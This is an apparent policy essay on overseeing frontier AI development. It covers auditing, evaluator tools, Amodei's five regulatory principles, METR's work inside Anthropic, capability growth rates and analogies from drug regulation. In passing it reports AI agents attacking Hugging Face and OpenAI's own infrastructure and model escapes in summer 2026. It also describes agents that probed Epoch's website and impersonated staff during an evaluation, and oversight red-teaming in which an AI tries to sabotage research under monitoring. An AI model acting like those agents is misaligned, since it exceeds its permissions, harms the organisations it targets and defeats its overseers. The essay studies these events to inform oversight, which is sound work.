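1. An independent auditor chooses a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to the way a model is trained, and studies it.
2. The employees responsible explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis.
3. Between them, they must show a deep understanding of its design, what the code does and how they produced it. They must also be familiar with the main results, but need not explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can fully do that.
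4. If they fail, they stop developing the contribution, and the company holds back any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem. They can appeal.
5. If a team fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release products and must withdraw the affected ones.

Auditors would need to examine only a sample of contributions. If staff did not understand 10% of contributions, auditing 20 at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one that they did not understand. Employees who knew they might face an audit would also have a reason to pay closer attention beforehand.

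The proposal addresses a weakness in the EU Code and in company policies, which mainly set limits according to what a model can do. A company could stay within those limits while its staff lost track of how it built the model. But a comprehension audit cannot replace a safety test, because someone who fully understands a dangerous experiment would pass. It would also take up senior researchers' time, and companies would be reluctant to let an outsider stop a project over an oral examination. Bodkin and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators carry out the audits, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published terms include such audits.

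### Using AI to check AI

Evaluators, like the staff they examine, are tempted to rely on error-prone AI agents. METR and Redwood, for example, used such agents for most of their reading on the Hugging Face breach.

AI tools are most useful when a person can easily check their answers. An evaluator can read a message flagged as suspicious in a minute, but nobody can confirm that 70,000 messages contain nothing suspicious without reading them all. If evaluators read a random 300 and found no problems, they could be about 95% confident that the tool had missed problems in no more than 1% of the messages. That could still be 700 messages, and one plan to falsify records might change the evaluators' conclusion.

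Evaluators can also hide known problems among the records and count how many the tool finds. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal, oversight red-teaming, in which a company has an AI system try to sabotage its research and checks whether its monitoring catches the attempt. These tests cover only problems that people have thought of, so a tool could pass and still miss a new kind of deception. Using another developer's model as the checker would reduce the risk that it shares the faults of the model it checks, though companies may not want to send their secrets to a competitor's product.

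Evaluators have to check the AI tools they use, but checking a sample of the tools' work takes much less time than doing all the work themselves. They can safely use the tools to search for problems faster, but need far more evidence before relying on them to declare that no problem exists.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the five principles:

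1. Companies would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or private testers it had authorised, would test and audit models. If the risk was unacceptable, officials could stop a model's release, training or internal use.
3. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
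4. A much more capable new model could not help improve the next generation for about 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Models that reached certain levels of ability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or officials could halt their training or deployment.

The law would cover training and internal use, where the Hugging Face breach began. It would let states set stricter rules in most areas, and complying with it would not protect a company from negligence lawsuits. On all these points, it would go much further than Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October.

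The waiting period, the most unusual idea, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors with no human involvement. Amodei thinks today's AI cannot do this but may be able to soon. The wait would give researchers time to study a model before it influenced its successors.

Suppose a developer begins a new generation of models every 120 days, and each finished model would normally help with research the whole time. A 90-day wait would cut that help to 30 days. Older models could still help during the wait, so development would slow but not stop. If the cycle fell to 60 days, a model could not help with its immediate successor at all. So the wait would restrict companies most when development was fastest, which is when people would most need the extra time.

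Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, between a sixth and a quarter of the proposed length. During those days, the company may not use a new model that advances the frontier in research to improve later models, though staff may use it for safety and security work once they have found it safe to use internally. In the example above, the company could still use the model to improve later models for 106 of the 120 days.

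Either version would be difficult to enforce. A method that makes a model better at finding faults in safety software may also make it better at writing training software, so a company could describe the same project as safety research or as ordinary development. An embedded evaluator could examine records of how staff used the model, but would need a rule for classifying mixed projects. Anthropic currently decides which projects are exempt and which models count as advancing the frontier.

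Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continue. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work, and says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no particular incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

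This is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the August pauses, which followed attacks on real organisations. But it is hard to verify from outside, because only Anthropic knows whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November. METR's team may have enough access to find out.

### Too weak or too strong

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Some critics want stronger measures. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the plan's waiting periods were too short and that nothing in it would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities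 and to pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, make a more technical objection. They argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. If they are right, evaluators could approve a dangerous model after an honest review, and their approval would make the public less cautious. Evaluators can still stop a model with an obvious fault, but the uncertainty is a good reason not to treat a clean test result as proof of safety.

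Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He favours pausing research as soon as possible and using the time to seek an agreement with China. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. A 90-day wait would use up only a quarter to half of that lead, even if it delayed American companies by the full 90 days. Several years of slower development would far exceed the lead, so Lifland's plan depends much more on an international agreement than the 90-day waits do.

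Others think the plan would give officials too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. His criticism is fair after the June order against Fable 5, although Amodei does ask for clear procedures.

Le Pogam also expects the rules to protect the largest companies from competition, but the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so it would not affect most start-ups. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors. Freedom Bunker says Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, including one after Anthropic's planned training date had presumably slipped. A legal limit would at least apply equally to American competitors. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports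 a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts they would have much force. A company could write a risk assessment that technically complied with the law but revealed little, and an audit would not help much unless someone had to act on its findings. Much would depend on how Congress wrote the standards that allowed officials to stop a model.

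Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them, because the only federal bill it has promoted is the October draft. He suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

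## The cases compared: who decides, who checks and how long each step takes

The table compares METR's work inside Anthropic with eight other ways of controlling frontier AI. Some are operating and others are only proposals, so the last column includes both actual and planned times.

| Arrangement | Rule-setter | Verifier | Who pays the verifier | Who can stop a model | Time taken or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
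| OpenAI's own checks (Hugging Face breach) | OpenAI | OpenAI staff; METR and Redwood afterwards | OpenAI; METR took free computing credits but no fee | OpenAI | 9 days from break-in to discovery; tests stopped the same day |
| Export order on Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Amazon before the order; Anthropic and CAISI mainly after it | The companies for their own tests; the public for CAISI's | Commerce Department | 3 days from release to order; 18 more to its withdrawal |
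| White House Accord | White House and six companies | External auditor | The company | Nobody, under the accord | 3 months to hire an auditor; 4 to set minimum standards |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Parliament and Council set the duty; the Code and the provider fill it in | Provider, then AI Office | Provider, then the public | European Commission | 24 months from entry into force to enforcement powers; 22 more days to the first requests |
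| California and New York laws | Legislature sets topics; developer sets limits | Developer; state reviews incident reports | Developer; state for its own reviews, with a levy on developers in New York | Nobody, under these laws | 3 months from signature to effect in California, a year in New York |
| Illinois law | As in California | Auditor hired by the developer | Developer | Nobody, under this law | 18 months from signature to the audit duty; then yearly |
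| FRONTIER Act, July text | Congress sets a general standard; officials and verifiers fill it in | Licensed private verifier | Developer | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | About 2 years to the first assessment; then at least every 6 months |
| Industry body, Thomas's design | Industry body, under a government supervisor | The body's examiners | Levy on computing power | The body before deployment; the supervisor afterwards | No timetable; Hassabis's similar plan allows up to 30 days for a review |
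| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Donors and public bodies | Anthropic | About a month from pledge to access |

OpenAI and the Commerce Department acted fastest because neither needed anyone's agreement, and neither first asked an independent verifier to examine the evidence.

The European Commission is the only active verifier that takes no money from developers and can withdraw a model. It has been much slower than OpenAI, and by 4 December it had not opened a formal case over the Hugging Face breach. But the Commission has to establish that a company broke the law, while OpenAI only had to decide to stop its own test.

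### How fast the models improve

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, is one measure of how much AI changes during these delays. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure with colleagues at METR, horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. They have grown faster since. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, after METR corrected a statistical error in March 2026, the trend since 2023 showed horizons doubling every 129 days, or just over four months.

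*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the update, the doubling time is 3.6 months and GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). As a rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, so the two rates imply doubling times of about 4.3 and 3.7 months. This is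 weak confirmation, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had measured.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He estimates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates based on Epoch's index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

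OpenAI's data still show rapid improvement. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 23% of those tasks without help in March and 46% in October. By October they also completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, a higher rate than they had managed in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at March's success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, but the figures suggest that a seven-month doubling time does not overstate progress on real work.

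### How much changes during a delay

If time horizons double every *d* months, then over a delay of *t* months they grow by:

growth factor = 2^(t/d)

With a four-month doubling time, a year contains three doublings, so the factor is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

| Delay | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review before release | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Six months between audits | 2.8 | 1.8 |
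| One year between audits | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months from the AI Act's entry into force to its enforcement powers | 64 | 11 |

If a company's best model has a ten-hour horizon at one audit, its best model at the next audit a year later would have an 80-hour horizon at the faster rate, or 33 hours at the slower one. The last row also applies to the FRONTIER Act, because its first assessments might arrive two years after the bill became law.

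Small errors in the doubling time have large effects over long delays. The 95% confidence interval around the 129-day estimate runs from 104 to 158 days. Over 24 months, a doubling time of 104 days produces growth by a factor of about 130, while 158 days produces a factor of about 25.

Past measurements offer a rough check on the formula. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists OpenAI's o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026, an 18-fold increase in 14 months. The formula gives an 11-fold increase for a four-month doubling time and a fourfold one for a seven-month doubling time. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, so even if the figure for o1 was exact, the true increase could have been from about eightfold to a hundredfold. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest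 tasks and estimated the times for the rest, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it revised the test in January.

A longer horizon does not mean a proportionate increase in danger. METR's chart covers mainly programming and AI research, and The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. A model could get much better at programming without giving more help with a biological weapon, or its developer could improve its safeguards too. But a small increase in ability could be enough to make a particular attack possible.

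Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth look more impressive than it was. It matters less for recent models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes.

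The November update also found that progress on tasks with checkable answers did not carry over fully to tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Seven weeks in the lead

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch's index had changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A 30-day review takes up more than half of that time, and a year between audits is more than seven times as long.

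A new leader may be only slightly better than the old one, so the seven-week figure reflects competition more than the size of each advance. Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index since it published the finding. In November, it tested the two models then at the top, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own office work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that neither met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

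Even so, a certificate for one model can soon be of little use in judging the most capable system on the market. One solution is to examine the company instead. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed developers' most capable internal models and how the developers used and monitored AI. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

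### When only one side has the evidence

A company can revise its safety policy in days, but without a verifier the public has to take its word that it is following the policy. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement may have been honest, but readers could not tell from it how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

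METR had been examining the same question inside Anthropic since 12 August, in a project separate from the September pledge on embedded evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the project for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when other developers' models were included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

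Even this check left the public relying heavily on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but it does not rule out giving it to a government agency in confidence.

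According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's estimate can't settle whether it has, because its baseline is the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the pace from 2018 to 2024. For now, Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, which it also set.

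Anthropic kept developing models during METR's 11 weeks of work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training one internal model in August or September and another in September or October, so both training runs probably ended during that period.

The Fable 5 order was also a fast decision without an independent check, but in this case the public had to trust the government instead of the company. With a four-month doubling time, waiting a week for CAISI to test the jailbreak would have corresponded to growth of only about 4%. But that figure doesn't measure the damage attackers could do in a week with a jailbreak that already worked, so an emergency order may sometimes have to come before the test.

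### What happens after a bad report

A verifier with no standard to apply and no power to stop a model can only report what it finds. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that gave little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a month later. METR could not have stopped the release, and no outside standard specified how strong Anthropic's argument had to be.

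A company can also respond to criticism by limiting future access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies grant access to groups such as METR at their own discretion, and contrasts this with the stricter independence of bank examiners. Because donors fund METR, it does not risk losing a fee if it criticizes a company, but it still needs the company's permission to get access.

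But reports can be effective even when nobody can enforce them. The researchers from METR and Redwood who found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system could not order OpenAI to do anything, but OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use. It had good reason to fix them, since its agents had already attacked its own infrastructure. A company has much less reason to cooperate when a finding threatens a profitable release. Gujarat's dirtiest factories improved most because an honest report about them was likely to lead to a severe penalty.

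### Laws that outlast their tests

AI tests go out of date quickly. Suppose the longest tasks in a test are eight times as long as the best model's time horizon. The horizon reaches them after three doublings, which takes 12 months at the faster rate and 21 months at the slower one. If the AI Act had listed those tasks in 2024, they would have been out of date before the Commission could impose a fine.

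A statute that is slow to amend can still last if it specifies the outcome and lets others revise the tests, as Article 55 does by leaving the methods to the Code of Practice.

The Act's high-risk rules also leave others to define the measurements, but legislators postponed the rules partly because the standards were late. Flexible tests help only if the first set is ready when the duty begins.

A flexible test also cannot correct a mistake in the law's scope. If the research exemption covers the Hugging Face breach, the Commission cannot fix the problem by improving the Code. Exemptions are harder to change than tests, so legislators should be especially careful with them.

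### How a test can change the rule

Lawmakers who leave the tests to others may give away more power than they intend. If a law applied to every model with a time horizon above ten hours, for example, whoever chose the success rate used to measure that horizon would decide whether the law covered an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR put that model's horizon at 16 hours or more for a 50% success rate, but Naam puts it at four hours for an 80% success rate.

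Other choices would remain. METR found that the trend in time horizons was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate. Counting those successes would give a model a longer horizon than rejecting them. METR makes these technical decisions for research, but under such a law they would determine companies' legal duties.

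Gujarat is a partial exception. The state had set a numerical limit for dust, which engineers could measure reliably, so private auditors had no legitimate say in how much a factory could emit. They could falsify a reading, but a second measurement could expose that.

Delegating a test transfers more power when the test requires more judgement. Boeing's role was similar to an AI evaluator's. The FAA wrote the safety standards, but whether the MCAS flight-control software met them depended on Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react. Governments could keep more control over AI rules by setting the required success rate and deciding what counts as cheating, while letting specialists write and replace the test tasks.

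### Which delays to shorten

Some delays come from a shortage of staff and equipment. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to run a single time-horizon evaluation, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In theory the test runs take about a day, but the software often breaks and people have to review suspicious results. More engineers and reviewers would shorten the evaluation, which could otherwise take up half of a 30-day review. More funding would also help the EU's small evaluation unit.

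Evaluators still have to be careful when they test faster. Epoch AI reports that in October, AI agents probed its website and impersonated its staff during an alignment evaluation involving Trajectory Labs. The agents did not reach any private data. A regulator that told evaluators to work faster without paying for better isolation could cause more such incidents.

Other delays protect people from unfair decisions. A company needs time to read an accusation, reply and appeal, and the public needs time to comment on a proposed rule. One way to tell the two kinds of delay apart is to ask whether extra staff could shorten a step without reducing anyone's chance to respond. For example, officials with more help could read a company's answers in two days instead of two weeks, but giving the company only two days to write them would make the process less fair.

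Cutting these protections would often save little time. Under the FRONTIER Act, requesting a hearing on an emergency order and getting a decision could take up to 40 days. A four-month doubling time means growth by a factor of 1.3 over those 40 days, compared with 64 over the two years that might pass before the first assessment. The provisional order would also keep the model restricted during the hearing, so the public would not bear the risk of the delay.

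Court appeals are harder to fit into this timetable because they can last for years, and a company that wins may by then have lost most of the suspended model's commercial value. Courts could hear these cases ahead of others and appoint technical advisers, which would save time without limiting either side's arguments.

The AI Act's 24 months included both kinds of delay, with a year's notice for providers and another year for the Commission to prepare. But the Code of Practice appeared so late that providers had only about three weeks' notice of the details.

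## What the choice between innovation and safety leaves out

Politicians and technology executives often describe delays like these as a trade-off for safety. They reason that oversight slows AI developers, which postpones benefits such as new medicines and gives foreign competitors time to catch up. But oversight also makes a disaster less likely, so a government has to decide how much progress to give up for safety.

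David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argues for giving up very little innovation for safety. He warns that a regulatory agency would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments where Americans queue for driving licences (Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026)). He expects that models would wait in similar queues for approval while China carried on without such delays. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August that delaying American models "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). When several AI executives called for a slowdown in September, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins" (KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)).

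Some of the people most worried about AI also see the question as one of speed, but reach the opposite conclusion. Senator Bernie Sanders says that a driver heading for a cliff should "hit the brakes".

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a review process. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

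The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

Even a ban needs someone to decide what it covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a press release in Orlando Advocate, describes AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". A model that equalled professionals in programming, law and chemistry but did badly at most other work might be illegal under the first wording and legal under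 the second.

Officials would still have to choose which tasks to use and which people to compare the model with. METR's and Epoch AI's November tests, which used different tasks, gave very different impressions of OpenAI's newest models. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the choice of test could determine whether a company had committed a crime.

### What French firms lost

Regulation can reduce innovation, and some of the best evidence comes from France, where many labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. A firm with 49 may hesitate to develop a better product, because success would require hiring more staff, and the extra rules would then apply.

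*The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) measured the effect of regulation by comparing firms just below the 50-employee threshold with firms further from it. An early version counted patent applications across a sample of more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021). The share of firms that innovated dropped among those with just under 50 employees. Firms normally innovate more when demand for their products rises, but this response was weaker just below the threshold. Using a model of the whole economy, the researchers estimated that the rules reduced total innovation by 5% to 6%.

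That is a substantial loss for rules that did not target research. The rules may still have been worthwhile, since the estimate leaves out whatever workers gained from them. According to a Cato Institute research brief on the study, the harm was also confined to incremental patents, those that improve existing technology. If a firm expected a breakthrough, it would grow far beyond 50 employees anyway, so the threshold gave it little reason to hold back.

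Frontier developers resemble the ambitious firms more than the hesitant ones. A company whose revenue is tripling every year is unlikely to stop at $490 million to avoid California's $500 million threshold. The computing threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer can plan a training run that ends just short of 10^26 operations. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to stay below a threshold by adding duties gradually, as the FRONTIER Act does with its three tiers. The French loss came partly from imposing many duties at a single threshold, and a government could spread them out without making them less strict.

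### A rule that cost progress and safety

Oversight does not always improve safety. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives the example of nuclear power. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of kinds of reactor that varied widely in efficiency and safety. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, came to dominate the industry worldwide, even though experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety.

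The commission had made its judgement too early and then made it hard to revise. Bryan and Teodoridis see a similar danger in limiting the size of AI models. In 2024 they pointed to growing evidence that more complex models might be easier to align with their users' intentions, in which case a size limit would block the safer technology. That evidence looks less reassuring now, because the escapes of summer 2026 involved very capable models, but Bryan and Teodoridis's warning about writing a technical judgement into law still holds.

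They conclude that governments should usually hold companies liable for harm after it happens, and restrict a technology in advance only when the harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable. Help with biological weapons arguably meets all three conditions. Loss of control is harder to classify, because nobody knows exactly what form it would take.

### Lawsuits in place of approval

According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks also thinks product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI developers. In his view, a company that fears its own model can slow down without anyone's permission and already has a financial reason to do so. Europe's new strict liability rules start on 9 December.

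Liability has the advantages of creating no queue and leaving the decision to the people who know most about the model. But it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so even if it sold everything at that price, it could not cover a catastrophe that cost $1 trillion, or compensate anyone who had died.

Victims would also have to find out who had harmed them. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. A court would then have to decide, perhaps years later, how careful the developer should have been. Judges and juries would in effect write the safety rule, and the parties' expert witnesses would do much of the checking. A government that chooses liability still needs incident reporting and preserved records, because without them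 many victims could never bring a case.

### How drug reviews became faster

In June, Sacks warned that an "FDA for AI" could make the United States lose the AI race to China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines in the United States, and critics have long blamed it for keeping useful drugs from patients. But the agency became much faster in the 1990s while keeping its basic standard of proof, which suggests that a strict regulator doesn't have to be slow.

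The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 required drug companies to pay fees towards the cost of reviewing their products. The FDA used the money to hire hundreds more staff. In return it accepted performance goals, including a decision within 12 months on 90% of standard applications by 1997. The median approval time for a new drug fell from around two years before the law to around one year by the end of the decade.

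Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that patients and companies gained a total of $14–31 billion, which they converted into 140,000–310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they counted the years of life lost to drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the total was 56,000 years. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is two and a half times the highest estimate of the harm.

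The fees may not have been essential. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* that approval times depended more on the amount of money for review staff than on its source. Congress could probably have achieved much of the improvement with taxes. Under the fee system, the industry negotiates the FDA's performance goals with the agency each time the law comes up for renewal, a drawback that taxes would have avoided.

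The deadlines also caused problems. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems after they went on sale, including withdrawals and severe warnings. Reviewers may have had too little time to discuss doubts that arose late. Difficult drugs might also take longer to review and be riskier whatever the deadline, but that would not easily explain why the problems were concentrated among drugs approved just before it.

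AI reviews with a fixed length could have the same weakness. If a tester found something strange on day 28 of a 30-day review, the deadline would create pressure to approve the system. A regulator could let testers extend a review if they gave a specific written reason, which would keep routine cases quick without forcing an early decision on hard ones.

### One model under two systems

Regulators have to choose between speed and safety only when there is no way to get more of both. In 1992 the FDA had too few reviewers, so it could improve both by hiring more. Amodei made a related point when Sacks accused him of wanting rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. He replied that whether regulation entrenches large companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

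Two countries can set the same limit and end up with different delays and levels of danger. Suppose both forbid releasing a model that helps novices complete more than 30% more steps towards making a biological weapon. A developer submits the same model to both. The model is particularly good at explaining why an experiment has failed, and without better safeguards it would help novices complete 45% more steps.

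| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the test | Officials, two years ago | Specialists, who revise it every quarter |
| Who runs it | A contractor chosen and paid by the developer | A team assigned by the regulator and paid from a common fund |
| When testing starts | After nine weeks in a queue | During training, on early versions of the model |
| Result | 20%, a pass | 45%, a fail; 10% after the developer adds safeguards |
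| Delay to release | 12 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Extra steps with the released model | 45% | 10% |

Country A's test has no tasks on failed experiments, because models from two years ago could not help with them. The contractor notices the gap but wants to keep its client, and the regulator's few staff check only that the paperwork is complete. The model passes after nine weeks of waiting and three of testing.

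Country B's team has already studied earlier versions, so it needs only a week to confirm the problem in the finished model. The developer spends two weeks on new safeguards, and the team spends two more testing them. A harmless model would have gone on sale after one week.

The example is invented, but its parts come from real cases. In Gujarat, assigned auditors reported more truthfully than those the factories chose, and the FDA sped up after it hired more staff. Country B's system costs more to run. If it needed 20 extra engineers at $1 million each per year, the regulator would spend another $20 million a year. But if the model brought in $2 billion a year, releasing it seven weeks sooner would earn this one developer about $270 million in revenue.

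Zuckerberg's objection is partly about how a review works. In his August essay, he preferred "close proactive collaboration" between developers and the government to "a rigid process and review timeline" (Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*). Country B collaborates early and has no fixed timeline, but its regulator can refuse a release, which collaboration alone would not allow. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog* relays a report that when Trump called him in August, Zuckerberg opposed a national regulator but did not ask the president to drop the idea, asking instead that anyone appointed to it share Trump's light-touch views. He evidently thought the people running the regulator would matter as much as its legal powers.

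The staff is the hardest part of Country B's system to copy. The FDA had reviewed drugs for more than half a century before 1992, so Congress could improve it by funding more of the work it already did. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the United States has no public body with comparable technical and legal capacity for AI. They call the shortage of suitable laws and agencies that has built up "regulatory debt", and want Congress to create a new expert agency instead of adding more improvised measures. That is probably the right long-term answer, but building such an agency could take years, and a country that started now would spend some of that time closer to Country A than to Country B.

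### Delays that good design cannot remove

Some trade-offs would remain even in a perfectly run system. If Country B's developer could not find a safeguard that worked, the model would stay off the market for months, and people with harmless uses for it would go without. An extra week of testing might reveal a rare danger, but it would also delay every safe model by a week. A better-staffed regulator can learn more each week, but it must still decide when to stop testing.

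The Sanders–Casar pause is the clearest case. Its purpose is to stop development, so even skilled administration could not prevent the loss of innovation. Supporters and opponents have to argue about whether the danger justifies that loss.

A government can sometimes reduce the loss by allowing a technology into use in stages. Bryan and Teodoridis describe a proposal by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman for technologies whose harms may be irreversible. Regulators would keep such technologies out of high-risk sectors until experience in safer ones showed that the harms were unlikely. For example, offices might use an AI system for a year before a nuclear power plant did. This approach helps prevent accidents where the system is used, but it helps much less with a model that could escape from an office onto the internet.

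### When the disagreement is about risk

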